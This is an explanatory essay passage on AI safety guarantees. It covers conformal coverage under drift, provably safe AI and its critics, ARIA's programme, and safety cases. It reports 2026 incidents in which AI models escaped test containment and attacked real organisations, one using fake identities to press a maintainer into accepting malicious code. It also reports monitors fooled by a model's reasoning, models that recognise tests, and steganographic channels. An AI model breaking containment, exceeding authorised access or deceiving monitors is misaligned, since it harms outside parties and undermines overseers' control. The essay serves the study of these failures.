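Another response is to adjust the range after every outcome, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. In the bus example, each miss might widen the margin by 0.9 minutes and each success narrow it by 0.1, so the margin holds steady only if one journey in ten is a miss. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives the guarantee for this kind of rule. If errors never exceed 60 minutes, the number of misses stays within 61 of its target, whatever the data. Over 10,000 journeys the target is 1,000 misses, so there will be between 939 and 1,061.

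The method needs no assumption about drift, but it does need the true outcome soon after each prediction, and it guarantees only average coverage. A margin of 61 misses means very little after 100 journeys, and many of the misses could fall on the same icy morning. Controlling the average too tightly also does harm. Even with perfect ranges, chance alone would typically move the number of misses by about 30 in 10,000 journeys. Gui and colleagues prove that forcing the average much closer to the target than chance allows necessarily makes coverage at individual moments less accurate, even when the data are exchangeable.

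Engineers can also test for drift. One family of tests ranks each new error among the earlier ones and places imaginary bets on the ranks, starting with a stake of 1. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the bets are fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *WATCH* (2025) develops such tests for monitoring AI systems in use.

These tests can miss very large changes. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated pairs of numbers in which the first helps to predict the second. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the stake grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When the averages moved to 20 and 10 instead, the second number still depended on the first in exactly the same way, so the scores did not change and the test detected nothing. Coverage did not suffer either, so missing the change did not harm the predictions. However, Szabadváry warns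 that an adversary who knew the scoring rule might be able to design a change that escapes detection.

Tests that look for any change in the data can raise alarms over harmless changes. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, two such tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish harmless shifts from disastrous ones. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% in validation and later from 12% to 100%.

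### Measured coverage for language models

Researchers have measured losses for language models that range from slight to severe. *COFT* (2026) calibrated a method for Llama 2 on one set of prompts, then tested it on prompts in a different style and on different topics. It estimated ρ at 1.3 and 1.4, which implies coverage of at least 87% and 86%. The measured coverage was 88% and 87%.

Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open models on questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several fell short on more than half of their pairs. They then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject. This raised every model's median coverage but made the prediction sets somewhat larger, and it requires a batch of questions from the new subject in advance.

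Coverage can also fall sharply when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the numerical precision and temperature at which eight small models ran. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers.

| Source | Change after calibration | Coverage without change | Coverage with change |
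|---|---|---|---|
| *COFT* | Style of prompts | 91% | 88% |
| *COFT* | Topic of prompts | 91% | 87% |
| Doula and Mühlhäuser | Settings, DBpedia-14 (text classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% on average, 82.7% at worst |
| Doula and Mühlhäuser | Settings, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% on average, 78.9% at worst |
| Doula and Mühlhäuser | Settings, MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% on average, 50.8% at worst |

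Temperature can do this even when the model's ranking of the answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prediction set includes every answer above 25%, so the first two are in the set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the second answer drops out. A fall from 90% to 51% means that the distributions of scores before and after the change were at least 0.39 apart.

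Guarantees of factual accuracy are just as sensitive to changes in the data. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a method that splits a model's answer into separate claims and deletes those that score below a calibrated threshold. The method guarantees that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, will contain no false claim. When the calibration claims came from a different model, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Calibrating with the same proportion of false claims brought accuracy back to the target, but the filter then deleted every claim in many more answers, and an empty answer counts as accurate.

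Doula and Mühlhäuser had more success with a cautious remedy. They calibrated each model separately under all 12 combinations of settings and used the largest of the 12 thresholds. This brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case, again with larger prediction sets, but it works only for combinations included in the calibration. They recommend that anyone who publishes a coverage figure also report the settings behind it and how far coverage falls when those settings change. The operator controls these settings, though not the questions users will ask next, so a program can compare the settings with the calibration record before the model answers anything.

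## The proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a world model

A conformal guarantee covers how often a model's answers are right, but not what happens when someone acts on them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about those consequences. Its 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

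### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate that others can check, and the output can take effect.

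Suppose an AI plans tomorrow's output for every power station in a region. The world model would contain the equations for how electricity flows through the grid and a range for demand at each hour. The specification might be that no line carries more than its rated load. The certificate would prove that the plan meets this specification for every pattern of demand in the range. Because the proof is about the plan, nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at it. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal, since large neural networks are very hard to interpret.

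Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The table shows the lowest level, a middle one and the highest.

| Part | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the property must hold in every possible world |
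| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Under the proposal, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher, which can report after a finite time how much it has not yet covered. A high level for one part does not make up for a low level in another. A level-10 proof about a level-1 world model, which is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, establishes only how the system behaves in that simulator. The top level for world models suits few purposes, because a property that holds in every possible world can't depend on anything particular to ours, such as what a drug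 does to a patient.

### Allowing for errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate by including more possibilities than can really occur. A proof that holds for all of these possibilities also holds for the real world if the real world is among them. This is the same idea as an uncertainty class in robust control.

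The proposal expresses doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It instead suggests listing the actions each person might take and requiring a proof that holds for all of those actions. The RSS driving rules treat the driver in front this way, assuming a limit on how hard that driver might brake.

Some doubt can be expressed as a number. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

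(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an AI makes one decision per second and the world model has a one-in-a-million chance (ε) of being wrong each second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and almost zero for a year. These figures are pessimistic because they treat every error in the model as a disaster. But ε may be an underestimate. An AI that searches millions of plans for the one with the best predicted result may choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low.

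Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest proving safety for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Proofs about short periods are easier. But 24 consecutive one-hour guarantees still combine to 91.7% for the day, unless each new check uses fresh observations to correct the model.

The proposal would add a runtime monitor that hands control to a backup system when observations contradict the world model. In its example of an automated car, the backup has a more modest specification and weaker assumptions about the road. Such a backup would help on the wet road described earlier, where the fallback relied on the same false braking figure as normal driving. This works only if designers can find a backup whose assumptions really are weaker.

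### The critics

Andrew Dickson objects that biology, people and societies have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof. He compares the proposal with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software but proved nothing about the physical landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

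Even a complete set of rules would need initial conditions, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure them in enough detail. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same resolution would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and will not cover the AI threats that worry people most, since nearly all of those involve human bodies or minds.

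Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, and was offered co-authorship. He criticizes over-approximation, which means checking plans against a set of possibilities meant to include the real world. He considers it laughable to claim that anyone can produce approximations that are both sound and informative. A set wide enough to be certain to contain the real world may include a disaster after every action, so that no plan passes. A narrower set lets some plans pass, but then somebody has to show that it contains the real world. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, and about powerful general AI when arguing that it matters, though he accepts that these are often different advocates.

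Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless to anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but a weak one of the design, because the proof is conditional and the monitor checks whether its condition holds.

During a discussion of provably safe cars, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would require an exact measure of the system's uncertainty about things it has never encountered. For example, new kinds of personal transport keep coming onto the market, and their riders' movements are hard to predict. He suggested "provable safety modulo assumptions" as a better name for the field, where "modulo" means "setting aside", and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The title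 of the essay under discussion now includes the phrase.

The name is more accurate, and it fits every guarantee from LQG to conformal prediction. But Doyle's LQG counterexample showed that relying on few assumptions isn't necessarily safe.

### Where the two sides part

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, conceded a good deal in reply to its critics. Ammann does not think the method suits chatbots, because natural language is too open. Nor does Ammann think it suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In Ammann's view, it suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In these domains, a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature.

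With those concessions, the dispute is mostly about cases between grids and chatbots. DNA synthesis is a good test because Dalrymple and colleagues describe an easy version and a hard version. In the easy version, a synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, prefers a machine that makes only sequences a biosafety board has approved. Either way, biologists draw up the list, and the proof has to show only that the machine follows it.

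In the hard version, an AI judges whether the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit for any sequence. Dickson had this version in mind when he wrote that one would have to simulate a whole human body for years. His criticism is fair for this version, which is one of the proposal's worked examples, though one reader called it unfair because the proposal asks for much less elsewhere. Including the hard version also makes it fair to complain that advocates move between easy and hard domains.

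Ammann suggests using a cautious approximation to make the hard version easier. To prove that a virus cannot infect people, one would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable because it is meant to be cautious. Ammann admits that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

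Checking one pair of proteins at a time avoids simulating a body, but the class of dangers it covers has gaps. It could miss influenza viruses, which attach to sugars on the cell surface, HIV, which normally needs two different surface proteins in turn, and bacterial toxins, which can kill without any virus. Tests of one control loop at a time missed the instability of the spinning satellite in much the same way. Biologists know about these cases and could add them, but it is harder to show that there are no others.

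Human psychology poses a similar problem. Ammann wants to use AI systems that may be capable of manipulating anyone who deals with them directly, and one critic asked how anybody could over-approximate human psychology. Ammann would try to avoid having to do this by limiting how much information the AI can convey. Suppose 1,024 plans all meet the specification. An AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them. If the verifier also has a proof that only one answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This is ingenious, but it assumes that nobody learns anything from how long the AI takes to reply, and seL4's confidentiality theorem did not cover that kind of channel. The critic also asked what share of economically valuable work has a provably unique answer. That share is probably small, although Ammann would accept a cap on the number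 of possible answers instead.

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds compare the proposal with the certainty its name suggests, while Dalrymple and colleagues compare it with testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. But tests can also expose assumptions that nobody wrote down, as a ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have done. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves want to use a range of methods, including tests.

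A less convincing argument for the proposal is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model of the world.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

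Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing this work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

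The programme changed course in November 2025. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit group to develop specialised machine learning, but cancelled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

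ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. That work was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved this false. The programme's managers noticed the failed assumption in time to redirect the money.

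Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, judging that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million would go to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, with the first applications in cybersecurity. The tools should also help people check specifications and find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

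The theory teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* still list sound over-approximation as a goal, though Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless. Their modelling languages are meant to handle uncertainty whether or not it can be given a probability.

Results outside software are still modest. One team has studied pharmaceutical supply chains, which are close to the kind of domain Ammann recommends. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test actual systems.

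In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight-week cycles in which a separate team attacks each verified system. This is sensible because attackers do not have to respect a proof's assumptions. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call on the same theme.

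The critics can fairly point out that the programme has retreated to software, where nobody doubted that proofs were possible. One of them had already objected that better software security, though welcome, isn't really an AI safety agenda. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure limits the damage a rogue AI or its user could do. AI has become very good at writing proofs, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows, but Dickson did not think proofs were the hardest part. He had predicted that AI would not help much with modelling the physical world until it was too late.

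Some researchers now have AI learn the world model as well. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a system explores small puzzle-like worlds, works out their rules and proves what any sequence of actions can or cannot achieve, including sequences it never tried. When a prediction fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular rule. Actions in these worlds are discrete and have immediately visible results, so a wrong rule is much easier to catch than it would be in a hospital or a market. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) acknowledges that verifying a world model's code mostly moves the gap between model and reality into the specification and perception, rather than removing it.

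### An uncertainty class for a hospital and for a chatbot

A proof about an AI's effects needs an uncertainty class, meaning a set of ways the world might behave. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models whose error researchers can measure. These measurements help only with conditions that resemble past ones, so someone still has to decide what else could happen.

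Suppose an AI orders a medicine for a hospital, and the specification is that the medicine never runs out. The uncertainty class might allow demand of up to 40 boxes a day, deliveries that take up to 5 days, and stock records off by up to 10 boxes. The verifier would then reject any plan that waits to reorder until the records show fewer than 210 boxes, which is 5 days of maximum demand plus the maximum record error.

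The limits have to be chosen together, because an epidemic could easily both delay deliveries and double demand. The AI has to reorder at 370 boxes if deliveries can take 9 days, at 410 if demand can double, and at 730 if both can happen. A monitor that waits for a delivery to be late would act too late, since the shelves may be empty by the fifth day. It would have to watch for earlier signs, such as a supplier that has not confirmed dispatch. The backup supplier must not depend on the same factory as the regular one.

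The class includes more than demand and delivery times. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews how errors enter at six stages of a system's operation and lead to unsafe decisions. The table applies those stages to the hospital and to a chatbot that advises people on personal problems.

| Stage | Hospital orders | Chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Staff miscount the boxes | The user leaves out something important |
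| State and memory | The records omit an order already placed | The chatbot's picture of the user is out of date |
| Dynamics | Demand or delivery time exceeds its limit | The user, or someone they tell, reacts unexpectedly |
| Evaluation | The records count expired boxes as stock | People disagree about whether the advice did harm |
| Action | The supplier never receives the order | The user follows only half of the advice |
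| Feedback | Sales look low because the shelves were empty | Users who came to harm do not return to report it |

Someone could use records and contracts to defend a limit on most of the hospital's errors, but nobody can do that for the chatbot. If the class contains everything a reader might do, it contains a reader who responds to any given reply by hurting someone, so only a system that never replies can be proved safe. Ammann's plan for ARIA mentions specifications that compare the risk of harm with what would happen if the system did nothing. The proof still fails under such a specification, because the class also contains a reader who does harm only after a reply. Leaving such readers out means assuming that they don't exist, which is unlikely to be true among millions of users.

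The developer could instead estimate from past conversations that harm follows at most one in a million of them. This statistical claim would weaken if the users or their questions changed.

Narrower properties of the same chatbot are easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, and that AI hardware works only in certain places or for a limited time. An uncertainty class for these properties would have to include hardware faults, wrong settings and determined intruders, but it would not need a theory of how people respond to advice.

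## AI security tests in 2026 that were not isolated as assumed

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models had reached real systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. This happened even though keeping a computer off the internet looks like one of the easier safety properties to establish, since a computer either has a connection or it doesn't.

The argument for running these tests had the same form as a formal guarantee, although nobody had proved the environments secure. If the environment is sealed, the argument went, nothing the model does inside it can harm outsiders. Safety arguments for AI commonly assume a sealed environment, especially in tests of hacking ability, where developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes testing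 without those safeguards as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### An open connection that nobody checked

Anthropic was testing versions of its model Claude on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

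On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

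The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abort its task | As part of the exercise |
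| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and took data | As real, but a permitted target |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by a company that installed it | As simulated, despite many signs that they were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | As a copy of the internet, until it concluded they were real and stopped |

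Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic stated its assumption in the prompt to the model but did not list it as something for a person to check. Neither company had properly tested the connections before the runs or watched the logs during them. The false statement may also have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

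### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were simulated. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. Besides the open connection, it now blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the task continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying even when this could do harm.

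The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this of only 1% of them. It could evidently recognise the signs but rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45%, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

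Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access came immediately before its next action. The figure fell to 40% when three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action. An instruction at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

The replays also undercut Anthropic's earlier optimism about the research model. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had originally backed off, it backed off again only about 5.5% of the time, so the one good outcome had been little evidence of how the model usually behaves.

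The false belief also affected the monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the reasoning that a model writes between actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Like the braking fallback on the wet road, the monitor relied on the assumption that had failed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it caused.

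Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and found that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor built with known incidents in mind may do less well on new ones.

### A test with internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a different problem in the same month. It had deliberately given models internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly to measure what a capable human attacker could do. The tests relied on the models not using that connection against outsiders, rather than on isolation.

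AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

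These counts are an unreliable guide to how often a single run would go wrong, because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The assumption about internet access, like the unprotected number in Ariane 5's software, came from an earlier generation, and nobody checked it against the new one.

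Mistakes in the instructions made some exercises seem impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed the models towards forbidden methods. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the models also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the necessary instructions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack at AISI with simulated responses to find out whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation. During long tasks, a program periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, each adding a statement or clue that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the edits did not lower the attack rate,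 and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Anthropic's replays had seemed more hopeful because a plain statement about the public internet stopped the original attack. The two results come from different incidents, but the timing of the information may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next action and followed the model for five turns, whereas AISI put the information in a summary and let the model work for up to 50 turns. If instructions become less effective as quickly as Anthropic's reminders did, AISI's replays are the better guide to long tasks.

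Five of the other six models in these replays also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A safety argument based on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong depends on the model acting in line with those answers, an assumption that these experiments contradict.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. In the table, the second column gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the share in which it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

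| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
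| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but this isn't very reassuring because the main stated reason was the difficulty of the attack. A more capable version with the same inclinations might attack more often.

Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory from any of these figures assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. This assumption can fail when the model recognises a test. If it treats its surroundings as fake, it may behave worse than it would in real use, so the test overstates the danger. If it detects an alignment test, it may behave better, so the test understates the danger.

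The second error is more worrying for a safety argument. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests and sees no attacks. If the tests are representative, the developer can be 95% confident that the true attack rate is below 3%. But if the model recognised 90 of the tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 10 are informative, and the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 26%.

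It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, its answer included testing alignment in 45% of runs. The reasoning may leave out much of what the model can recognise, but the question may also prompt the idea.

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

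Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training affects alignment. It left certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training because it suspected they made the model lazy, and its tests at the time showed only a small loss of alignment. It later trained another copy from the same midpoint in training, with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. But the scores come from simulated tests, and the extra training might also have made the copy better at recognising such tests. Järviniemi and colleagues seem right not to say with any confidence that better alignment caused the attack rates to fall.

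The rates also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Anthropic's simulation of such exercises found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. For the two newer models, these figures are at least 30 times AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action as harmful, and its automated tester tried to provoke them, so neither set of figures estimates how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

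A more realistic test would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes a set-up that the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. GPT-6 Astra's 89% suggests that researchers may have to keep improving such set-ups to prevent new models from recognising them as tests.

Until then, bad results are more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's output described real people as simulated while it was attacking them.

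### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reports in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

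OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the fixes. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment by trying to escape. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also wants developers to document such safeguards before each frontier training run, as a step towards full safety cases.

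The 35 seconds start only when a person or system orders the halt. In Anthropic's tests, about six months passed between the first known incident and the discovery of the open connection. Anthropic stopped testing on the day of the discovery. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring, not designed to watch the test, raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Even an instant halt would have shortened that episode by less than 2%. Automatic detection is therefore probably a more valuable fix than a faster halt, provided it covers connections nobody knows about.

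Continual testing can find those connections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that its testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These discoveries show that the tests are demanding and that it would have been unsafe to assume isolation from the design alone. When the agents find nothing, OpenAI will know only that its current models found no way out, so it will need to repeat the tests with each stronger model.

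AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Under this rule, a test's safety should not depend on the model's behavior. Developers can't apply the same rule to many of the agents they sell, because customers want those agents to read websites, send messages and change files. These agents have an open connection by design, as AISI's test did, so their safety depends partly on how the model behaves.

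## How AI safety cases should report, monitor and bound failed assumptions

A company can't prove how AI agents that can browse the web and change files will behave, so it needs another way to argue that they are safe enough. Several AI developers have turned to safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A useful safety case states which assumptions its argument needs, how the company will notice when one fails, and what will limit the harm.

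### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an AI system cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The evidence might be that the system failed 50 hacking exercises. The case then needs an argument for why this evidence supports the claim. Here the argument has to include the assumptions that the exercises were no harder than real attacks, that the system was really trying, and that an attacker could not improve it with extra tools. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases that attaches evidence directly to a claim much like this one, without the argument that would let a reader see the assumptions.

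A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or an inference. For example, if the system recognised the exercises as tests and failed on purpose, its failures are not evidence of inability. Whoever writes the safety case can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining risk.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021, includes a search for defeaters. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* as combining a positive view of the case, a negative view and an assessment of residual risk. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which roughly means that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

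Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that isn't true but is true enough for the decision at hand. A control engineer's nominal model is an example. Barrett and colleagues propose that a company search for its simplifications and show that each is true enough. This needs care because whether a simplification is true enough can depend on the controller. In Doyle's LQG example, a 1% error in the gain would have been harmless with a different controller on the same plant.

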